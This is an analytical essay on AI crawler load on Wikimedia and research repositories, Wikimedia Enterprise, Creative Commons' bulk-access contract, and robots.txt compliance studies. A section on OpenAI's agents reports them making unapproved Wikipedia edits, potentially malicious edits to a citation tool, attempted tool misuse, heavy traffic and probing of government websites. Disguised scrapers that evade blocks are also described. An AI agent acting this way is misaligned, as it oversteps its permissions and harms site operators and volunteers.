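Most research repositories are much smaller than these archives. A university library might run one on a single server, with a few thousand theses and articles and one part-time administrator. Their operators want machines to copy the records, and many repositories support a protocol that lets a harvester request everything that has changed since its last visit. But AI crawlers often ignore it and request page after page, including search results that the server has to generate each time.

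In April 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, an international association, surveyed its members about bot traffic. More than 90 percent of the 66 respondents reported that aggressive bots hit them, usually more than once a week, and often caused slowdowns or outages. That June the GLAM-E Lab, a research group at New York University and the University of Exeter, published a survey of libraries, museums and archives. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots collecting AI training data.

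These surveys show that the problem is common, but not how common. Both were small, and administrators whose servers had just crashed were probably more likely to answer. The respondents also could not be certain what the bots were for. Some crawlers use false names and spread their requests over thousands of internet addresses, so that each request seems to come from an ordinary reader. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has far more engineers and detailed logs, describes the same kind of strain.

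Administrators first limited the number of requests from each address and blocked the worst offenders. When crawlers switched addresses, some administrators blocked whole networks or countries. Others put the site behind a commercial filtering service or required visitors to solve a puzzle.

Anubis, a free program released in 2025, gives the visitor's browser a puzzle. The browser must use trial and error to find a number that, when hashed with text from the server, produces a code beginning with several zeros. Each character of the code has 16 possible values, so a code with four leading zeros takes about 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. After a short wait, a reader can browse for days without solving another puzzle, but a crawler that changes its address or discards its cookies has to start again each time.

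Anubis mostly stops crawlers that cannot run a script. The computing power it requires is a minor part of the obstacle, because an ordinary processor can make millions of attempts a second. A well-funded AI company can adapt its crawler in an afternoon, but a graduate student's program for collecting theses, or an index that helps readers find free copies of papers, may stop working.

Creative Commons has this problem in mind when it warns that such defences "treat all machine use as the same". Blocking hurts web archives in particular, since a page that the Internet Archive cannot copy may be lost when a repository closes. Many administrators make exceptions for search engines and established harvesters, but someone has to maintain the list of exceptions, and a new research project won't be on it. A small repository may do better to publish its whole collection as a single compressed file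 and point crawlers to it, as arXiv does on a larger scale. However, a crawler that ignores the harvesting protocol may also ignore the file.

### The ACM's licence

Some publishers have responded by changing the licences they recommend. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, made its whole digital library open access in January 2026. Its authors can choose between CC BY and CC BY-NC-ND, which forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. According to Creative Commons, the ACM now recommends CC BY-NC-ND, and other open-access publishers are also using that licence as "a mechanism of control".

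Creative Commons warns licensors that bans on commercial use or adaptation mainly restrict people. A Wikipedia editor, for example, can't copy a diagram from a paper with such a ban into an article, because Wikipedia accepts only material that others may adapt and use commercially. An AI company covered by a copyright exception can still train on the paper.

Under CC BY-NC-ND, a publisher or author can still sell AI companies permission to copy a paper for training, which CC BY already grants. A company might pay to be sure its copying is legal, or to get clean files and fast delivery. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it more than $10 million for access to its content. If courts accept that training is fair use, the permission will be worth little in the United States, and companies will be paying mostly for the files.

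## Paid access and access contracts at Wikimedia and Creative Commons

The Wikimedia Foundation also charges companies for files and delivery. Unusually, it can't sell permission to use Wikipedia's content, because the editors have already given that permission to everyone, and the foundation told Judge Stein that training was probably fair use. Its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which it announced in 2021, sells speed, volume and reliability.

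### What an Enterprise customer gets

Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) describes three ways to receive articles. The On-demand interface returns the latest version of a single article. The Snapshot interface supplies a whole language edition as a file, updated every hour. The Realtime interface streams changes as editors make them.

Suppose a vandal rewrites the honey bee article to say that bees hibernate underground, and an editor corrects it four minutes later. The foundation also publishes free download files, but only about twice a month. If one of them included the vandalised version, a chatbot that relied on it could repeat the mistake for weeks. A customer on the stream would receive the correction almost immediately. A team training a model needs speed much less and would probably take a snapshot.

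Enterprise also saves customers much of the work of cleaning data. Wikipedia's tables and footnotes are hard for software to extract from a web page, and Enterprise delivers them as structured data. It also gives each article two scores, one for how badly it needs more sources and one for how unreliable its existing sources are.

Companies with modest needs can use a free tier. The paid tier is for very high volume or speed and includes a contractual guarantee of service. The articles are the same ones everyone else can read, under the same CC BY-SA licence.

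A contract can require much more than CC BY-SA, which requires credit only when someone shares protected text. It could require a customer's chatbot to link to Wikipedia even when it takes only facts from an article, or require the customer to stop crawling the public site and replace outdated copies. It can also require payment.

Outsiders can't see which of these duties customers have accepted, because the agreements are private. Wikimedia Enterprise's financial report for 2024–25 credits long-term contracts with reducing the burden of scraping. It says only that the contracts improve the foundation's ability to "advocate" for better attribution practice. That wording suggests the foundation still relies partly on persuasion, even with paying customers.

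### Customers and revenue

Google became the first paying customer of Wikimedia Enterprise in 2022. The Wikimedia Foundation announced the deal that June, along with one that gives the Internet Archive the service for free. In January 2026, Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. It had already named several smaller companies, including the search engine Ecosia and the model developer Pleias.

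Wikimedia Enterprise took in $3.4 million in the year to June 2024. Khattar and Kostakis are therefore wrong that the foundation began pursuing paid-access deals only after Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged AI companies to pay in November 2025.

Enterprise's revenue rose to $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, or 4.0 percent of the foundation's total. It had expenses of $4.4 million, made its first full-year profit, and finished repaying the foundation's investment. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reported the result in the *Signpost*, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers. DeepLearning.AI's article *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* greatly exaggerates Enterprise's 4 percent share by ranking it with donations as the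 foundation's main source of revenue.

Wikimedia Enterprise had 13 commercial customers on its paid tier in June 2025, though some were still on trial or paid in kind. Contracts signed after that month belong in the next year's accounts. The foundation did not disclose the price of the deals it announced in January 2026. It also lets customers stay anonymous, so OpenAI or Anthropic may have been paying even though neither was named in the January announcement.

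A foundation policy formalised in May 2025 caps revenue from Enterprise at 30 percent of the foundation's annual total, so that most of its money keeps coming from small donations. Based on 2024–25 revenue, the cap would be about $62 million, more than seven times what Enterprise earned that year. The foundation also reviews every prospective paid customer for human rights risks and notifies its board of large or unusual contracts in advance.

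### Heavier machine traffic and fewer readers

In April 2025, Wikimedia Foundation engineers reported that bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. They blamed most of the growth on programs that collect openly licensed pictures for AI models. They also found that bots accounted for 65 percent of the most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of page views.

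The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, so a reader in Singapore who opens the honey bee article usually gets it from a machine nearby. A request for a page that few people read is "expensive" because it has to travel to one of the main data centres, which uses more of the foundation's resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, while a crawler works through everything, including an obscure village's article and its old revisions.

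The extra load from crawlers leaves less capacity for surges in human traffic. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long Wikimedia-hosted video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. For about an hour, some of the foundation's network connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The foundation is used to surges after a famous person's death, but crawlers had already taken up much of its spare capacity.

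Meanwhile, the foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views over the preceding months were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It counts a view as human if its filters do not classify it as automated. It had just improved those filters, after an apparent surge of readers in Brazil turned out to be mostly bots built to look like people. The 8 percent is approximate, because any bots still counted as human in the 2024 figures would exaggerate the fall, while any in the 2025 figures would understate it.

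AI explains only part of the reported fall. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington study which found that the AI-written summaries above Google's search results reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure. A foundation engineer quoted by Oltrepier and colleagues put Google's share of incoming page views at 60 percent. On these rough figures, the summaries would have reduced Wikipedia's incoming page views by about 3 percent, well under half of the reported fall.

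The decline also began before chatbots. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calculates in *Wikipedia at 25* that page views have fallen by 9 percent since 2016, while the internet grew by 83 percent. He calls the essay a wake-up call. The foundation now describes the combination of fewer readers and more bots as "a structural shift" in its 2026–27 plan.

In December 2026, a Wikipedia banner asked British readers to donate because hardware costs were rising. Many people on social media responded by pointing to the Wikimedia Foundation's assets, which *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (International Business Times UK, 2026) puts at $328 million. But the case for charging AI companies doesn't depend on the foundation being poor, because someone who gives £5 to keep an encyclopedia online probably doesn't intend to pay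 for Meta's downloads.

### Scrapers that do not pay

The Wikimedia Foundation can control how quickly its servers respond to companies that copy Wikipedia's text, but it can't stop them from copying it. It asks automated programs to identify themselves, limits their requests, and blocks those that ignore the limits. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the foundation is slowing access for certain scrapers. The foundation's 2025–26 plan aimed to cut scrapers' requests by 20 percent and their bandwidth use by 30 percent. In a post on the next draft plan, it promised stronger protection against "bot abuse" and more revenue from Enterprise.

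These limits work against crawlers that give their real names, but much less well against disguised ones. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a TollBit report that 30 percent of all web scrapes violate robots.txt. TollBit sells websites a way to charge crawlers, so it has an interest in a high number, but the Wikimedia engineers' trouble with disguised bots shows that the problem is real.

A developer whose crawler has been slowed can still get Wikipedia for free through the download files, Enterprise's free tier or Common Crawl's archive. The foundation is happy for developers to take the files, which cost it much less than millions of separate page requests. But because of these free sources, it can't charge much for the text itself, so Enterprise has to earn its money from convenience. That is easier with companies that run chatbots and search engines, which need fresh articles every day, than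 with a company that only wants to train a model and can download a free file once.

### CC Signals becomes a contract

Few stewards of shared works could copy Wikimedia Enterprise, because an organisation such as a museum with one lawyer and no sales staff would struggle to negotiate with Microsoft. Creative Commons is designing a standard contract for such organisations, much as it wrote standard licences so that photographers did not have to write their own.

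The first CC signals were machine-readable requests that a developer could ignore. Creative Commons held a workshop in London about making them enforceable. In July 2026 it reported in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* that most of the discussion favoured new legal tools, though some participants dissented. Creative Commons then asked stewards of large collections what they needed.

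By November, Creative Commons had settled on a contract for bulk access. *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) explains that an organisation would use the contract when it offers a collection through a programming interface or as a dataset download. The first users would be stewards of public-domain and Creative Commons-licensed material, but any organisation that provides bulk access could adopt the contract, whatever the licence on the works.

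On 2 and 3 November, Creative Commons met in Chicago with a group that included several organisations exploring early adoption of the contract. The participants came from the Wikimedia Foundation, The Conversation (a news site written by academics), Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum in Oslo, and Civic News Company, a nonprofit publisher of local journalism. Attending did not commit any of them to using the contract. Creative Commons plans to release a public alpha, an early version for testing, in early 2027.

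Credit is one of the harder drafting problems because a contract cannot sensibly require a developer to name the sources of a particular answer if nobody can trace them through the model. Creative Commons treated credit as a preference in its first signals, but by May 2026 it had decided that "attribution must be a requirement" (*From Signals to Infrastructure*, 2026).

Creative Commons has responded with a concept called SourceConnection. Attribution under its licences links an identifiable work to the person who made it. SourceConnection aims more loosely to make "connections to sources more transparent", as Hollich puts it. A workable duty to disclose sources would have to depend on something the developer knows, such as which collections it downloaded. For a system that retrieves pages, the duty could be to show a link beside the answer. For a trained model, it might be to publish a list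 of collections, which would at least let the Munch Museum show its funders that AI companies use its pictures.

In December 2025 Creative Commons said it cautiously supported pay-to-crawl schemes, in which a website answers an automated request with a price and sends the page only after the crawler's operator has agreed to pay. It reasoned that a site that can charge machines may not need to put its articles behind a paywall for people. As conditions, it said that hosting companies should not switch charging on by default, that sites should be able to slow crawlers down rather than only block them, and that researchers, libraries and other public-interest users should keep their access.

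Creative Commons was by then working with the group behind Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets a site publish its terms for machines. It wanted RSL to include an option for developers to contribute to the commons collectively, so that payments would not only go from one company to one publisher. This matters for works with many authors or no living author. A payment for Wikipedia's honey bee article, for example, can't sensibly be split among the hundreds of people who have edited it.

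### What a contract can and cannot reach

Edvard Munch died in 1944, and the copyright in his paintings has expired in Norway, so a museum cannot license them or sue for infringement. But suppose the museum lets developers download its 20,000 high-resolution photographs of public-domain art in bulk after they sign an agreement. The agreement can require them to name the collection publicly and pay towards its upkeep. If a developer does neither, the museum can sue for breach of contract. Showing that its training was fair use would not help the developer, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

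European law allows this even for material that no intellectual property right protects. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), which concerned flight data, the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of an unprotected database may restrict its use by contract. Under the 2019 copyright directive, however, a contract can't take away a research organisation's right to mine works it can lawfully access. The directive doesn't protect the mining exception for companies in this way, so a contract can override it.

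The museum's agreement binds only the developers who signed it. If an employee at one of them posts the photographs on a dataset site, the museum could sue that developer for the leak, but it would have no contract with a second company that downloads them. The museum could forbid redistribution and ask for regular reports, but it can't easily get the files back once they are public.

Wikimedia also can't forbid redistribution of the articles, because CC BY-SA 4.0 bars anyone who passes on a work from adding terms that restrict the rights the licence gives to recipients. The foundation holds the editors' text under the same licence as everybody else, so this rule binds it too. It can charge for a fast connection and require credit as a condition of the service, but the licence still allows a customer to publish the whole encyclopedia as a free file. Creative Commons lists the preservation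 of open licences among its aims for the new contract, so it will presumably have to attach its conditions to the service as well.

Even a clear breach of contract may bring little compensation in court. Damages normally cover a loss, and a museum would find it hard to put a figure on the loss from a missing credit. The contract could fix a sum in advance, provided it is a reasonable estimate of the harm. Cutting off access is simpler. That could hurt a developer whose chatbot needs Wikipedia's latest articles, but it would not affect one that has finished downloading paintings from 1893.

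### Terms that US copyright law may override

In the United States, federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims fall under state law, so a court may dismiss one if it seems to use an agreement to protect what Congress chose not to protect.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the most helpful precedent for stewards. ProCD had combined thousands of telephone directories on a CD-ROM, which it sold cheaply to consumers on condition that they did not use it commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, enforced the condition even though it accepted that copyright might not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only the people who agreed to it.

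Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms, particularly for companies that host material they do not own. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. To prove it, Genius had alternated straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code. Songwriters and their publishers owned the lyrics, so Genius sued for breach of its terms of use. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was in substance trying to control copying.

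Judge Alsup took a similar view in 2024 in the social network X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells public posts. The posts belonged to X's users, and he objected that X was using its terms to build a private copyright system, under which it could forbid copying that the users or the law might allow.

This reasoning could easily apply to a steward such as the Wikimedia Foundation, which, like Genius and X, hosts other people's work. A contract saying only "do not train on these articles" would be an obvious candidate for preemption. Terms that require something other than not copying are less likely to be preempted. The Second Circuit held in 2012 that a promise to pay for using a television idea was not preempted, because copyright law contains no such right to payment. Promises to limit requests, report which collections a model used or contribute to a server's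 costs also have little to do with copyright.

Creative Commons also intends developers to agree before they receive anything, which helps against the argument that federal copyright law preempts the contract. The terms in the Genius and X cases applied to anyone who used a public website. A company that negotiates access, receives a password and uses a faster service for a year will find it harder to argue that the steward is imposing private copyright law on everyone. Preemption does not depend on this alone, though, and courts in different parts of the country could still reach different results on the same standard contract.

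### Whether charging is enclosure

Khattar and Kostakis write that Enterprise's deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure" because AI companies keep the profit from material that volunteers supply. They still want Wikipedia to charge, and propose a levy on high-volume AI use, calling such a price "a minimal condition for reciprocity". They argue that payment becomes enclosure when its terms are "opaque, concentrated, and negotiated without meaningful community oversight".

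Enterprise does poorly on the first of these tests because its prices are private and customers can be anonymous. It may also do poorly on the second, because the 30 percent cap covers all customers together and one company could supply most of the money. Khattar and Kostakis want a separate limit for each client or sector. As for oversight, the board hears about large contracts in advance, but Wikipedia's editors do not approve them.

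Nobody has lost access to an article because Google pays for a faster copy. The greater risk is that the Wikimedia Foundation could come to depend on a few companies. If they supplied nearly a third of its budget, they could influence it by threatening to leave. At the current 4 percent, that threat is weak, and the foundation could reduce it further by publishing how much its largest customer pays. Khattar and Kostakis also propose spending some of the income on Wikipedia's smaller language editions, which would give editors a visible benefit from the deals.

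Downes (2026) criticizes Creative Commons more harshly. Responding to its May 2026 plans for opt-outs and conditional access, he wrote that its work now has "everything to do with locking down content" and suggested that it might as well join a consortium for digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films and e-books. He would rather it helped build free language models that everyone can use.

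Downes is right that this is a real change, because Creative Commons gave people tools for removing conditions for two decades and is now writing one for adding some. The comparison with digital rights management is less fair. A bulk-access contract leaves the public web pages as they were, so a student can still read The Conversation and republish an article under its licence. A free language model would be welcome, but it would not cover the server costs of the sites its developers had crawled.

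Creative Commons replies that many stewards will otherwise close their collections. Its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, warns in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* that the only choices left may be "a free-for-all or enclosure". She and Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge call restrictions that people adopt to protect themselves "defensive enclosure". They use "extractive enclosure" for AI companies' practice of taking open material while restricting access to their own. They fear that the two together will produce a web where large developers and large publishers trade with each other and everyone else is shut out.

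The reply is persuasive for some of the organisations in Chicago but not for others. Cambridge University Press could put more of its work behind a paywall, and a contract might give it a reason not to. The Wikimedia Foundation could not close Wikipedia's text, because anyone could publish the existing copies elsewhere. Making conditions easy to set could also lead to terms on collections that were fully open. A museum that would never have hired a lawyer to restrict its downloads may adopt a free standard contract because other museums have.

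Creative Commons recognises this danger. One conclusion from London was that new tools "could go too far" in meeting creators' demands, which is partly why Creative Commons is starting with a small group of stewards. The alpha should provide some evidence on the dispute with Downes. Creative Commons will have a good answer to him if early adopters use the contract to release collections they had kept closed, but his description will be hard to deny if they mostly attach it to datasets that anyone could already download.

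## How AI developers have responded

Creative Commons' contract will not be ready for testing until 2027, so most evidence of how AI developers treat stewards' rules comes from weaker tools, especially robots.txt.

A developer may behave well for reasons unrelated to a steward's rule. The best evidence of influence would be a developer that changed its conduct after the rule appeared, gave something up, and had no likelier motive, such as a law, a lawsuit or bad publicity. OpenAI's training crawler shows how hard it is to separate these motives. In August 2023 OpenAI announced GPTBot and told website owners how to block it in robots.txt, a convention then almost thirty years old. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so the offer did not affect that model's training data, and novelists had begun suing the company that summer, giving it another possible motive.

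### Training crawlers

Many website owners restricted AI crawlers. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, measured these restrictions in several large web datasets. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, reports the group's main finding, that restrictions rose between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost none to more than 5 percent of the text, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

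*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024) found that the rise levelled off among popular sites and had partly reversed by October 2024. In the 14 months after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 484 sites removed a block on it. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. Stack Exchange also signed a deal and lifted its block, although its users write their answers under CC BY-SA and had no part in the negotiations.

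For publishers with content to sell, blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt was partly a way to open negotiations over payment. OpenAI's willingness to pay suggests that the refusals hurt it, though a deal also brings reliable access and a lower risk of being sued.

Individual artists were in a weaker position. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them and found that nearly all wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Squarespace, a website builder, lets users refuse AI crawlers with one click, but only 49 of the 293 artists' sites the researchers found on it had done so. An artist who hasn't refused therefore hasn't necessarily agreed to training, and the lack of a refusal is poor evidence of agreement.

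Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. They set up two websites that banned AI crawlers, one by using an asterisk to cover all crawlers and the other by listing AI crawlers by name, and logged visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the ban, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored the ban.

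In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots respond when the rules change. They used four versions of robots.txt on one busy university website, each for two weeks. The first restricted almost nothing. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third asked most of them to visit only a single folder, and the fourth asked most of them to stay out completely. Average compliance was 62 percent for the delay, 31 percent for the folder limit and 26 percent for the full ban.

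Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The comparison exaggerates this, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rules required it. The averages also mix large AI developers' bots with obscure scrapers. Under the full ban, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler requested only robots.txt. GPTBot's compliance was only 31 percent under the earlier folder rule, which may reflect a slow response to the new file or impostors using its name.

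Apple's crawler, Applebot, appears to have ignored the full ban, with 4 percent compliance, although it had obeyed the rules in Liu and colleagues' study. The most likely explanation is that the university's file exempted Google's crawler. Apple's published policy is that Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler if a file mentions that crawler but not Applebot.

The results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot meet much of the test for influence. Both stayed off the university website after its rule changed, in a country where robots.txt has little legal force and more than a year before the EU could fine anyone under the AI Act. Skipping one university website deprives a developer of almost no data, but skipping every site that refuses is a substantial loss if those sites include a quarter of the best-maintained text on the web. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic were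 already defending copyright suits and had good reason to look careful.

Both studies identify crawlers largely by their declared names, so they miss disguised scrapers. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared one.

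### Pages fetched for a user

A chatbot may also fetch a page when a user asks about it. Such fetches grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how online shops deal with AI agents. Developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches.

For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues put pages containing secret codes on two websites they controlled. Between September and November 2026 they asked AI services about the pages and compared the answers with the servers' logs. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had read robots.txt in the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary Mac browser and typically sent six requests per question. The researchers could not link any request for robots.txt to it.

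The two test sites allowed every crawler, so the test could not detect whether any would fetch a forbidden page. But a fetcher that never reads robots.txt cannot follow its rules unless it gets them some other way.

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to open pages on their sites, and it read robots.txt and did not open them. OpenAI has since dropped this rule, and its documentation now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person starts each fetch. The traffic that the rule covered was growing fast when OpenAI made the change.

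| Crawler | Purpose | Liu and colleagues, 2024–25 | Kim and colleagues, early 2025 (full ban) | Chen and colleagues, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Obeyed | 100% | – |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed | 100% | – |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | Read the file and ignored it | 3% | – |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | User's question | Obeyed when tested; made one unprompted visit without reading the file | 100% (13% under the folder rule) | Never requested robots.txt |
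| Claude-User (Anthropic) | User's question | – | – | Read the file before almost every request |

OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since nobody expects a web browser to consult robots.txt when a reader clicks a link, and Google has long exempted tools that users control, such as news feed subscriptions. But people who get an answer from a chatbot rarely visit the source. When the source is Wikipedia, they usually miss the full article, the edit button and any request for a donation. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1 percent of the time.

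The comparison with a browser is even weaker when a service reuses a page for different customers, because a browser does not share its saved pages with other users. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. Reuse reduces the load on a steward's servers, but a site that charges for each fetch is paid only once, however many answers use that page.

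It also delays corrections. If the services treat Wikipedia as they treated the test pages, ChatGPT could repeat vandalism for half an hour or more after an editor removes it, and Claude or Grok for a day or more. None of the services waited when an overloaded server returned a message to retry in ten seconds.

A website can mark a page with an instruction not to store it. On the test sites, Anthropic's fetcher ignored this instruction on 15 October but followed it from 17 October, with no obvious legal reason for the change. It did worse on public websites, where more than half of its answers about pages with this instruction came from copies at least a day old.

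Smaller companies may matter too. Liu and colleagues tested 23 crawlers that companies other than OpenAI ran for apps inside ChatGPT. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested the file. A steward who persuaded OpenAI to change its own policy would still have to deal with these crawlers.

### OpenAI's agents at Wikimedia

An agent works through a task in many steps and may open thousands of pages that no user asked about. Site owners have had trouble getting agents to identify themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a US case in which a retailer won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent whose developer chose not to identify it by name. An appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

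On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests to its projects, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, 2026). The agents had also made edits without the approval that Wikipedia's editors require for bots.

Almost all of the test edits were on practice pages, and general readers did not see them, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation considered some edits to a citation tool potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to misuse the foundation's public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that they had stolen information.

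The foundation said the traffic may have contributed to an outage of Wikidata's query service, which researchers and programmers use to search its database of facts. The outage began on 7 May and lasted almost four days. At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were using data more than 20 hours old. The limits engineers imposed also affected legitimate users.

OpenAI's share of the blame is uncertain. In its technical report on the outage, the foundation blames aggressive scrapers but does not name OpenAI. Novaknown points out that the service was already fragile and depends on database software abandoned by its developers in 2018.

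OpenAI said that it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The company calls such incidents "misaligned agent activity" and had notified more than 100 organisations of them by late September. In September it also paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Wikimedia had not yet published its findings, so their publication cannot have caused the pause.

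This failure differs from OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT-User because nobody at the company seems to have decided that its agents could ignore Wikipedia's bot policy. A developer can sincerely promise to follow a rule and still break it if its agents don't comply, and Wikipedia's volunteers have to clean up whether or not the violation was deliberate. At minimum, the foundation demands that nonprofit website owners be able to "easily identify" AI companies' systems and choose how those systems interact with its services. A well-run crawler meets the first requirement by giving its name.

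### Training-data summaries

Stewards need a developer to disclose its training data to learn what it took from somebody else's dataset, because server logs do not record this. The EU's AI Act has required such disclosure for new models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the official disclosure form as a "common minimal baseline".

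For months the largest developers did not use the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of their data with GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January, none from a major developer.

The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the earlier search, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also listed 46 models that still seemed to lack one. Stewards had asked for this information for years,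 and most developers supplied it only around the time they could be fined.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for its usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C, and Microsoft's for Phi-4 got a D and an F.

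These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law. In August it found that no developer had named the websites it crawls, although the form asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not give the version, so a museum could not check whether its pages were in that crawl. Developers also rarely explained how they choose public datasets or what they do when someone withdraws one.

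Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025. Part of the fall reflects harder questions and a different group of companies in the later edition.

Developers' documents contain some new commitments on opt-outs. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI says it takes steps to apply opt-out signals, including robots.txt rules for GPTBot, to public web datasets. If it does, a newspaper's block on GPTBot now also covers copies of its articles in Common Crawl's archive, at least where the signal is available. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not publish the filtered data.

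Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* says that ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt and does not open password-protected pages, but the notice lists datasets obtained from others as a separate source. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic began recognising a machine-readable signal that lets website owners say whether their content may be used for training, before the IETF had finished its standard for such signals.

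Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice, and both made their commitments once the Commission could penalise them. Most of the pressure probably came from the law, although the people who have argued for such signals since 2024 probably shaped the form of the commitments.

### Models built within the rules

A few developers have accepted much stricter limits on their data. Their models show what compliance costs.

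| Project | Rule for the data | Training text | Largest model | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | Leaves out sites that refuse AI crawlers, even in old crawls | 15 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters | About level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on general language tests (67.5 and 67.3 percent) |
| Common Pile and the Comma models (EleutherAI and partners) | Open licences and the public domain only | 8 terabytes; 1 or 2 trillion tokens per model | 7 billion parameters | About level with Meta's first two Llama generations at that size |
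| Common Corpus (Pleias) | Open licences and the public domain only | About 2 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters | Small versions built for retrieval compete with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at answering from documents |

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released the Apertus language model in September 2025. The team checked which websites were refusing AI crawlers in January 2025, then removed those sites from every earlier crawl. For example, if a newspaper first refused in 2024, its pages were removed even from Common Crawl data collected ten years earlier. The IETF's draft does not require this retroactive removal.

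Applying sites' refusals retroactively removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. Researchers at the Swiss universities trained small models with and without the refusing sites. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but the models trained without those sites did noticeably worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best material.

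Apertus was trained without text from those who refused, but most of its text comes from people who never gave permission. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI and its partners applied a stricter standard to the Common Pile, published in June 2025. They drew on about 30 sources, including Wikimedia's projects, PubMed Central and permissively licensed code from Software Heritage's archive, and left out works under NonCommercial and NoDerivatives licences. They could do this because the stewards routinely record a licence for each work.

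Much of the difficulty was that people had to check the sources by hand, because a Creative Commons notice on a web page may cover a photograph or an article that the person who posted it did not own. EleutherAI's team also had less text than some other developers, so it trained its Comma models on some of the same text several times. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and the version closest in size to the Comma models was clearly better.

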